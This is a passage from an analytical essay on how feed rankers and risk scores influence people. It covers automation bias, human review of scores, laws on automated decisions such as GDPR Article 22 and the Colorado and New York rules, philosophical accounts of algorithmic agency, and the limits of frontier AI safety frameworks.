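An ordinary A/B test cannot show whether ranking changes what creators produce. Hron and colleagues point out that a creator's posts normally reach viewers in both groups, and that creators take time to adapt. The short-video platform Kwai has tried assigning creators to groups along with viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that even then, a rise in the number of active creators is hard to detect in a single experiment because it happens slowly.

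Assigning individual creators to different formulas causes another problem. Creators compete for the same viewers, so extra exposure for one leaves less for the rest. Engagement from one group of viewers also changes what the algorithm then shows to another group, as *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains.

A better design would assign whole markets, like the citywide trial suggested in the last section. A platform could raise the weight of comments in 40 countries or language areas, in random order over two years, and later reverse the change in some of them. Researchers would track what the same parties and publishers posted there and compare it with their press releases and printed leaflets, which no feed ranks.

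If ranking matters, posts should become more negative soon after the change reaches a market, and the shift should be larger than in the press releases. It should also reverse at least partly if the change is undone. A rise in public demand for anger would affect the press releases too, and should not follow a random timetable. If competition between outlets were enough on its own to make posts negative, posts in crowded markets would be more negative both before and after the change. If competition instead amplifies the effect of ranking, posts in those markets should change the most.

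This trial would have the same weaknesses as the one in cities, since there are few markets to compare and publishers may use the same headlines in several of them.

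## Scores that people sign off

A feed affects people through what they choose to read and what publishers choose to write. A risk score usually goes to a professional, such as a lender or a doctor, who decides about someone else. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the score is only a suggestion (level 4). But if the professional accepts nearly every suggestion, the results are almost the same as if the system acted alone.

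### How advice becomes the decision

Poland's job centres are an extreme case. From 2014 their software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change a profile they thought was wrong. *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (Niklas, 2019) reports that staff changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. Niklas puts this down to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

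Disagreeing with the software usually takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose a clerk has 120 cases in an eight-hour day, or 4 minutes for each, and must write a 20-minute justification for every override. Overriding one case in ten takes four hours, which leaves only 2 minutes to read each file. A clerk who accepts every score can spend the full 4 minutes on each file or finish work early.

Supervisors also notice some mistakes more easily than others. If a loan officer approves someone with a high-risk label and the borrower defaults, the ignored warning is in the file. If the officer follows the label and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out, because there is no loan to repay. The officer therefore has a reason to follow high-risk labels even when they look doubtful.

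People defer to software even when they face no such pressures. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, either by acting on a wrong suggestion or by missing a problem that the software didn't flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

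| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind wrong. Few hospitals would keep software that made so many mistakes, and radiologists who used it every day might learn to distrust it.

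Training people to use AI may not be enough to stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. One group got a language model's advice with deliberate errors in half the cases, and scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The other group got advice without those errors and scored about 85 per cent. Since nobody worked without advice, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

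### When people overrule the score

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies what happened when a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

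The staff also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's choices with the result of following the score alone. The disparity between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 per cent under the score alone, but was 9 per cent with the staff's decisions.

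The hotline staff heard the caller's account, which the software lacked because its score came from administrative records. The radiologists had only the same image that the software had supposedly analyzed.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness.

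Reducing a score's influence doesn't guarantee better decisions, because reviewers can overturn right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects 3 of those mistakes but also overturns 5 of the 90 right answers, 12 cases end up wrong. The more accurate the model, the more right answers there are to overturn by mistake.

### A health score trained on cost

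In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* says the algorithm reaches over 70 million people. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the extra care would help them.

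The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted what patients would cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains that Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their lower costs looked like lower need. Suppose two equally ill patients cost $9,000 and $6,000 a year because the second has less access to a doctor. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier.

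Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software put forward automatically. Correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5 per cent, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

The 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Changing what a real model predicts has a smaller effect. When they trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. These figures describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so they may not hold elsewhere.

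The doctors in the process corrected little of this bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the programme with those whom different models would have picked, and found that the doctors reduced the bias far less than a model with a better prediction target would have. A doctor looking at one patient's low score has little reason to suspect it, and the pattern became clear only when researchers compared the scores and health records of nearly 50,000 patients.

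### Rents that landlords could refuse

Landlords who use rent-setting software have a financial reason to follow it when it recommends a higher rent, whereas the hospital's doctors had nothing obvious to gain from a biased score. RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents, which landlords are free to refuse. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported former employees' claims that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of the recommendations. No court has confirmed that figure.

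The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024. Its complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, accused the company of an "unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords". The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about rents and leases, which the company used to train and run its software. It also alleged that the software had features to limit price cuts, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The department said that rejecting a recommendation took more effort than accepting one because staff had to justify the rejection.

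In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month. The estimate depended on assumptions about what rents would have been without the software.

The federal case against RealPage ended without a trial. The two sides settled in November 2025, and Rico (2025) of the Associated Press reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. The settlement therefore contains no finding that the software raised rents. At the time of the deal, lawsuits by several states and a class action in Tennessee were continuing.

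ProPublica reports that RealPage agreed to stop offering software that bases its recommendations on confidential data shared among landlords, and to stop running market surveys to collect such data. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some of the training data must be at least a year old, and that the software can accept rents automatically only if a landlord turns that feature on. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) reports that the company also accepted three years of outside monitoring.

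Opinions differ on how much this will change. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, advises landlords that they can mostly carry on as before. Critics quoted by Common Dreams say that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

The rule on automatic acceptance changes a default but does not change the software's advice. A landlord who used to let the software set rents might now click "accept" every morning, and tenants would pay the same. The limits on data could have more effect because they reduce what each recommendation can reveal about a competitor's rents.

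### SCHUFA and the word "solely"

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether people will repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

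Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right to avoid a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

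In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court went through three conditions:

- There has to be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a probability.
- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Software alone produced the score.
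- The effect has to be significant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores "in almost all cases".

The loan officer's involvement didn't affect whether the "solely" requirement was met, because the court applied that word to the calculation of the score and not to the loan. The officer's behaviour mattered only for the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected people.

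The court also had a practical reason. If the loan refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The bank would, but it generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

Producing such scores is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that Germany's credit scoring law provided one, because that law covered the use of scores and not their production.

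How far the ruling extends depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of lenders. If a lender gave the same score little weight, the third condition might not be met. So a credit agency may need to know how its customers use a score before it can tell whether producing it counts as a decision.

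The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus". The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the rewrite would abandon the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft dated 20 February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appears to drop the change. Neither the proposal nor the later draft amended the law by itself, because the Parliament and the Council have to agree on a final version.

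### Three American tests

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers who use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a score counts as "substantially" assisting or replacing judgement if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

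The weight an employer gives a score can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a test score counts for 30 per cent of a candidate's total and two interviews count for 35 per cent each, so the test isn't the heaviest criterion. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, interview marks have a standard deviation of 5, and the three are unrelated, the test accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the totals. The test then largely decides who comes first, yet the employer may not need an audit.

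Employers also judge for themselves whether the law applies. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Each of the others may have broken the law or may have had no tool that met its definition, and outsiders couldn't tell which. In December 2025, state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one possible breach among 32 companies, but the state auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

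An early draft of California's privacy regulations covered software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the final version covers only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. The agency narrowed the test to simplify compliance and focus on riskier uses, but said it might revisit the definition. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

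California's rules count a reviewer's sign-off as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. But the software could fall outside the rules even if a reviewer who meets these conditions agrees with it every time.

Colorado's test is broader. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge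 by xAI could delay it.

The Colorado attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the same date, and in August proposed two tests for whether an output is too minor to count. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out the factors for each. Suppose a loan officer sees a high-risk label, reads the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. The first test considers whether the officer saw the label before deciding and whether the decision matched it, so the lender would struggle to argue that the label was too minor. The second gives more weight to the officer's study of other information, their expertise and their authority. In Byte Back's view, companies would find it easier to escape the act under the second test.

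The trade group CCIA (2026) asked the state to narrow the act by presuming that it doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output.

The table applies each test to a score that a qualified person reads, checks against other evidence and almost always follows. In the New York row, the score is for hiring.

| Law | What the test asks | Would it cover this score? |
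|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Does software alone produce a score on which the outcome strongly depends? | Probably, if a separate agency supplies it |
| New York City | Does the score outweigh every other criterion or overrule other conclusions? | Depends on how the employer combines them |
| California | Does software replace human involvement? | Probably not |
| Colorado | Does the score materially influence the outcome? | Probably, depending on the final rules |

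None of these tests fits feeds well. Colorado excludes search, content moderation, advertising and product recommendations from its list of consequential decisions, and California excludes advertising.

### What a reviewer changes

How often people accept a score is a poor measure of its influence. If a model and an officer each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82 per cent of cases even if the officer never sees the model's output. A low acceptance rate can also understate influence. A landlord who rejects a recommended rent of $2,000 and asks for $1,950 may originally have planned to ask for $1,800.

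Withholding the score at random gives a better measure of its influence. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment for some arrested people and not for others. The assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A score can therefore be an official part of a process and change few outcomes, though a single judge may not be typical.

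Human review can reduce a score's influence, but it doesn't always. The Allegheny staff had their own information and used it, while the Polish clerks hardly ever intervened, though they had the power to. In a case like Poland's, the main effect of having a reviewer is that decisions are called "human" instead of "automated".

Even a careful reviewer may do little about an error that the model repeats. In the earlier example, a credit model's mistakes fall mostly on freelancers. If loan officers spot one mistake in five, most of the wrongly labelled freelancers still go without loans, whereas correcting the model would help them all. Which freelancers miss out also depends partly on who reads their files.

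The American laws also give companies different incentives. In California, a business can avoid the rules by adding a qualified reviewer before the decision, however rarely that person disagrees with the score. In Colorado, the law still covers a score that matters to the decision, even if a person signs off. If a review is commercially reasonable, someone who gets a bad outcome can ask for one by a person who must not "default to the system output". This gives the reviewer a clearer job, but helps only people who ask.

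Regulators would need data on disagreement between reviewers and the software to tell an active reviewer from a nominal one. Colorado's act requires companies to keep records for at least three years to show that they comply. The act's examples of these records include version numbers and changelogs, but not how often reviewers overruled the software.

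## Whether influence without decisions is a form of agency

Courts have had to settle when a score amounts to a decision. A broader question is whether something that only influences people can be an agent, meaning that it acts rather than merely having effects. The size of the effect doesn't determine this, since a flood that changes thousands of lives is not an agent and a campaign manager who moves a few hundred votes is. Under the disputed idea of societal agency, a feed is closer to the campaign manager because the ranking system, together with its operator and users, acts on society as a whole even if it decides no single case.

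Whether influence without decisions is a form of agency depends partly on what "agency" means and partly on what counts as the system. A feed ranker like X's is a good test case because it has several layers: a model with fixed settings, the retraining that updates those settings, the experiments that compare versions, and the company that runs them.

### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination:

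- underspecification, or how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone spelling out how
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if someone built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions look a long way ahead

Someone who reviews research with a search engine still has to type the queries, pick the papers and write the summary. Software that did all of this given only the topic would be more agentic.

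The feed ranker's underspecification is fairly high, because X's engineers set the weights but the neural network learns from data which posts people will like or answer. Its goal-directedness is also fairly high, because it sorts everything by one number. Its directness of impact is low for what people do or believe, but high for the order of posts on the screen. The ranker does almost no long-term planning, because it scores each post separately. A recommender that maximised reward over a whole session would rate higher on planning, even if its users saw much the same screen.

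Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds mostly to directness of impact. In their view, many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator, but have no agency because they affect only the product they are making. A feed is nearly the opposite. Most of its effects happen through people, but it has an objective and engineers leave much of the method open. The four characteristics therefore capture something that autonomy levels miss.

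None of the four characteristics measures how many people a system affects, and there is no rule for combining them into an overall degree of agency. Chan and colleagues warn that low-stakes decisions can be destructive in aggregate, citing rent-setting software as an example. But they also say that many of the harms people attribute to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. A system can apparently do widespread damage with only a modest degree of agency.

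### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a sharper test, under which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it fails, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

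Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is on each side as often as before but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four.

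The formal version adds the condition that the adaptation must disappear when the action no longer has any effect. If the mouse landed in a random square whichever way it set off, moving the cheese would give it no reason to change direction. This condition separates a system that adapts because of what its actions do from one that merely tracks changes in the world.

Suppose users get tired of angry posts and stop replying to them. The table applies both conditions to three versions of the feed ranker.

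| System | Does its ranking change? | Would it still change if nobody saw the ranking? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with frozen settings | No | No | No |
| Model that engineers retrain on records of behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Process that picks models by A/B test | Yes | No | Yes |

The retrained model fails because its adaptation does not depend on its own effects. Even if everyone saw a chronological feed, engineers could still train the model on people's reactions, and it would learn that angry posts now get fewer replies. An A/B test works differently. If neither of two rankings reached the screen, the test would find no difference between them, and people's feelings about anger could not affect which one won. When the rankings do reach the screen, the test picks whichever gets more engagement from users as they are now. (This is the outer loop that can restore incentives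 a short-sighted model lacks.)

Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

X's model complicates the first row because it uses each user's recent history. Even with frozen settings, it will probably show fewer angry posts to someone who stops answering them. If the history is only an input, the model's rule has stayed the same, just as a thermostat's rule stays the same when it switches off in a warm room. If the stored history is part of the rule, the rule has changed, but the model still fails because the history would change in the same way if the user were looking at some other feed.

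Whether the method finds an agent can therefore depend on how an analyst draws the system, a common complaint about the method. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that analysts can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for the rules that govern it, and that the method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. It adds that the procedure is theoretical and that people cannot apply it in practice. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables and their level of detail can affect the result.

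A system can also pass the test easily if the people who build or run it are counted as part of it. An ordinary thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. So do a toaster and its manufacturer. A feed ranker and its product team are certain to pass, because the people on the team adapt.

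A more revealing experiment would be to remove the team temporarily. If the software went on running tests and adopting the winners, the loop would pass the test for agency without them. If it needed staff to read the results and choose, the agency would probably be theirs. Pinterest's case was mixed, because software searched for good weights but people noticed the problem with less active users and changed the cut-off.

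The test is also useful for checking safeguards. In an earlier paper, Tom Everitt (one of Kenton's co-authors) and others proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this may not work if engineers fit the user model to past behaviour, as they commonly do, because that behaviour includes people's reactions to earlier recommendations. If recommendations had changed people's opinions in a different way, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn to show different things. By this test, the recommender's influence on opinions is goal-directed, although nobody gave it the goal of changing them.

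### The company as the agent

The most familiar candidate for the agent behind a feed is the company. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that organised groups such as firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right. In this account, an agent represents how things are, has a goal for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by assuming that the firm seeks profit. If the best explanations need that assumption, List says, people have a provisional reason to believe it.

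A social media company fits this description well. Its test results and forecasts represent how things are, it has targets for engagement or revenue, and it acts by changing the ranking. The ranker is then part of the company, much like its accounts department. List suggests that weaker AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

But the definition doesn't clearly exclude the ranker. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that an earlier version, which List wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit, seems to admit many AI systems immediately. List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot. A feed ranker has estimates of what users will do, a score to maximise and a screen to arrange, so it arguably also qualifies.

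List says that the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one doesn't explain their behaviour any better. Even workers who go on strike together remain separate agents. A feed's users are more like the pedestrians. They influence each other, but they have no shared procedure for forming a view or a plan. This is a problem for societal agency, which counts users as part of whatever is acting. The company and its software may well form one agent, but a billion users don't become part of that agent just by belonging to the same causal system.

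Some philosophers deny that even companies act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes Velasquez's objection that actions always originate in a company's members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. This dispute matters less in law, where companies can already own property, sign contracts and be sued. Fourie therefore classes the legal agency of companies as conventional and that of individual AI systems as controversial.

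### Does talk of agency let people off?

A common objection to calling software an agent is that doing so hides the people responsible. Saying that "the algorithm" promoted a harmful post may make it sound as though nobody at the company did.

Chan and colleagues agree that people should answer for what their systems do, but they don't think this is a reason to avoid the word "agency". An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, but that doesn't mean the employee wasn't an agent. They chose the word to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. X's staff, for example, had complete control over the multiplier for friends' replies, but they and their critics still disagree about what it did to people's feeds.

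They also cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which people tended to hold the developers, rather than the robots, morally responsible. That is mildly reassuring, but a company facing a lawsuit has a stronger motive to blame its software than a survey respondent does.

For now, the law gives companies little chance to shift liability in this way. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that no legal system treats AI systems as persons, so they can't have legal duties or be liable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns against giving them legal personality. Legal personality can clarify who is responsible, but people can also exploit it to obscure who is responsible, and the resulting diffusion of responsibility would "hollow out" the law.

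List is more open to holding machines responsible, but only if they can judge whether their choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information to do so, and control what they choose. A feed ranker does not meet these conditions. It can lower a post that users are likely to report, but it can't consider whether the post is unfair. A company can consider that question because it has staff to raise it, and can act on the answer by changing the ranker's weights.

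Holding the company itself responsible also deals with cases where no individual did anything very bad. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

Something similar could happen with a feed if forty engineers each made one small change over two years, every change passed its test, and nobody measured the combined effect. Each engineer might have a good defence, but the company would still have failed to check the total. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that cases like the ferry support civil and even criminal liability for companies.

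List suggests that where an AI system cannot be responsible, its owner or operator could be strictly liable, and so pay for any harm even if nobody was at fault. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to a related proposal, under which someone else formally takes on the system's liability. It argues that such a transfer can fill a gap in responsibility only if holding the group responsible is already justified on separate grounds. For a feed it usually is, since the company chose the objective, approved the tests and kept the revenue.

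Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but still has to prove that the system caused the harm. In the earlier example of a ranking that moved 100,000 of 50 million votes, no individual voter could show that the ranking had changed their vote. A regulator could avoid this problem by basing a fine on the average effect.

List's proposals for AI concern autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, and society would have to decide which settings those are. A feed would never count as high-stakes if society considered only one post at a time.

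### Harms that are slight for each person

Some political philosophers think the more important distinction is between wrongs that one party does to another in an interaction, such as deceiving or exploiting them, and harms that appear only in the structure of a society or in a total across many people.

The distinction matters in the example of the 50 million voters. The ranking probably won't change any given voter's choice, and one changed vote would hardly affect that voter's life, so each voter has only a weak complaint. But a few people at the company could choose which side gets 100,000 votes, and citizens might reasonably object to that power even if nobody ever used it. Some philosophers call attempts to use it "stochastic manipulation", because the attempt to influence any one voter will probably fail, but enough attempts succeed to affect the group as a whole.

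The total influence does not depend on whether the software has a goal. If an engineer mistyped a weight in a way that favoured one side, the effect on the vote would be the same. But the objection to unaccountable power still assumes that somebody holds the power, so this approach makes the software's own agency less important without removing the need for agents altogether.

This approach has its own difficulties. Nobody has a personal right to a particular total, so people have to decide together what they want. Some remedies make the imbalance of power worse. If a government told platforms to promote reliable information, for example, the companies would gain even more say over what people read. A focus on totals can also neglect the few people whom a feed changes profoundly, who have serious complaints even if the average effect is small.

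### Agency between the user and the platform

In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) argues that it is a mistake to look for one owner of the agency. In this account, EU and UK laws on data, online safety and AI treat agency as something each user possesses, which is why they rely on measures such as consent, filters and the option to turn off personalised recommendations. Mbioh instead locates agency in the relation between user and platform, using the theorist Karen Barad's term "intra-action". On this view, the user's wish to watch the next video forms as the user and the platform respond to each other, rather than existing beforehand for the platform to discover.

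The 2023 trial on X gives this idea some support. Switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in every 100 to follow a conservative account. These people would not have done so without the algorithm, but they also had to press the follow button themselves. Removing either the algorithm or the user's action removes the whole effect, so each seems to account for 100 per cent of it. If so, it makes no sense to divide the effect into a user's share and a platform's share.

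Mbioh also makes a much stronger claim, that these systems predict behaviour so well that the gap between prediction and action almost vanishes. Mbioh suggests accuracy above 90 per cent for measures such as watch time, but the evidence for this figure is thin. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the systems control behaviour. If someone likes one post in twenty, a model that always predicts "no like" is right 95 per cent of the time without influencing them. Mbioh's argument relies on the law of large numbers, which makes averages over many people predictable, but not each person's behaviour. If feeds directed people this completely, field experiments should have found shifts of more than a few points.

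Mbioh is more persuasive about people in a crisis. Someone wondering whether to stop taking medication for depression might see sound medical advice or videos from anti-psychiatry groups, and whatever they linger on affects what the system recommends next. Researchers would learn little about this from an average over all users. They would have to follow the sequence of recommendations and responses among people in that situation.

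### What turns on the answer

The table sets out what each view implies for someone trying to deal with a harmful feed.

| Where the agency lies | Who is liable | What to measure | What to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ranker | The operator, because software can't be | The ranker's objective and how far ahead it plans | The model |
| In the ranker plus its testing loop | The operator | How the ranking adapts when users change | Automatic testing and release |
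| In the company | The company, and staff who approved or designed the system | What the company knew and what it aimed for | The target that the company set |
| Between user and platform | Probably still the company, since a court needs a defendant | Sequences of recommendations and responses | Personalisation |
| Nowhere, because influence is enough | Whoever controls the ranking | The average change against a comparison group, and who it falls on | Whatever an experiment shows to be the cause |

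The company or operator ends up liable in nearly every row, so whether software is an agent has less bearing on liability than the heated debate suggests. The question matters more when deciding what to switch off.

Suppose a regulator makes a platform stop rewarding predicted replies, and the share of hostile posts falls from 11 per cent to 7. If the rest of the ranker doesn't change, the share will probably stay near 7 per cent unless people start posting differently. But if the company keeps testing new weights to maximise time on the app, it may find that rewarding copied links brings many of the same posts back. After ten rounds of tests the share could be back up to 10 per cent, even though no one at the company meant to evade the rule. The regulator would need to keep measuring hostile posts and perhaps restrict the company's use of time on the app as a target, as well as the weight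 on predicted replies.

If the company stopped the tests, its feed would no longer adapt, but the current ranking would keep all its influence. Even switching off the ranker might not undo its earlier effects, since people on X kept following the accounts they had found through it.

### Which claims need the word

Showing causal influence is enough to support most claims about feeds and scores. An experiment can show that a ranking changed people's views on policy, or that a lower place in search results reduced visits to a website, without settling whether any software is an agent. A court can likewise award damages for a faulty boiler without treating the boiler as an agent.

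The word "agency" is more useful for predicting what a system will do next. "The feed is trying to make people angry" implies that it would find another way if the first stopped working. That is false of a frozen ranker and not quite true of a testing loop, which selects for engagement and would drop anger if calm posts did better. "The company's testing process will favour angry posts for as long as they increase engagement" is more accurate, and researchers can test it by changing which posts increase engagement.

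Blame requires not only this kind of adaptation but also the ability to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. People have that ability, and perhaps companies do, but a feed ranker does not.

Societal agency is the hardest claim to support. To support it, someone would have to show that it predicts something not already explained by a company with a powerful ranking system and a billion separate users, and so far nobody seems to have done so.

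## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat slow, widespread influence

A feed's influence can be limited without settling whether the feed is an agent, but someone has to be responsible for checking that influence. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI) publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes able to cause them. The frameworks deal mainly with sudden catastrophes and with AI that escapes human control. They contain little on slow influence over large populations, and mostly leave out the companies' own ranking systems.

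### OpenAI's five tests

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability of its models only if the resulting risk passes five tests. One test requires severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It drew partly on a framework from Meta, which also runs some of the world's largest social media feeds.

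The table applies the tests to a model that helps an amateur make a known biological weapon (a risk OpenAI tracks) and to a feed that gradually shifts political opinions.

| Test | Help with a biological weapon | Gradual influence from a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Only with several more steps between opinions and severe harm |
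| Measurable: tests of the model can track the danger | Yes | Hardly, because the effect depends on the users |
| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold | Yes | Possibly, if small harms count together |
| Net new: nobody could do it with the tools of about 2021 | Yes | Mostly no |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Yes | Seldom at once, sometimes hard to undo |

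Small harms can add up to the severity threshold as OpenAI's definition is worded, since it sets no time limit. If a shopping recommender cost each of a billion people $30 a year, the total would reach $300 billion after ten years. The definition was probably not written with losses this spread out in mind.

The "net new" test excludes most of what feeds do. Facebook and Twitter were already ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2021, so a feed that does the same damage today adds nothing new, however large that damage is. The test makes sense for a company that wants to know what dangers its latest models add, but it leaves older dangers for others to address.

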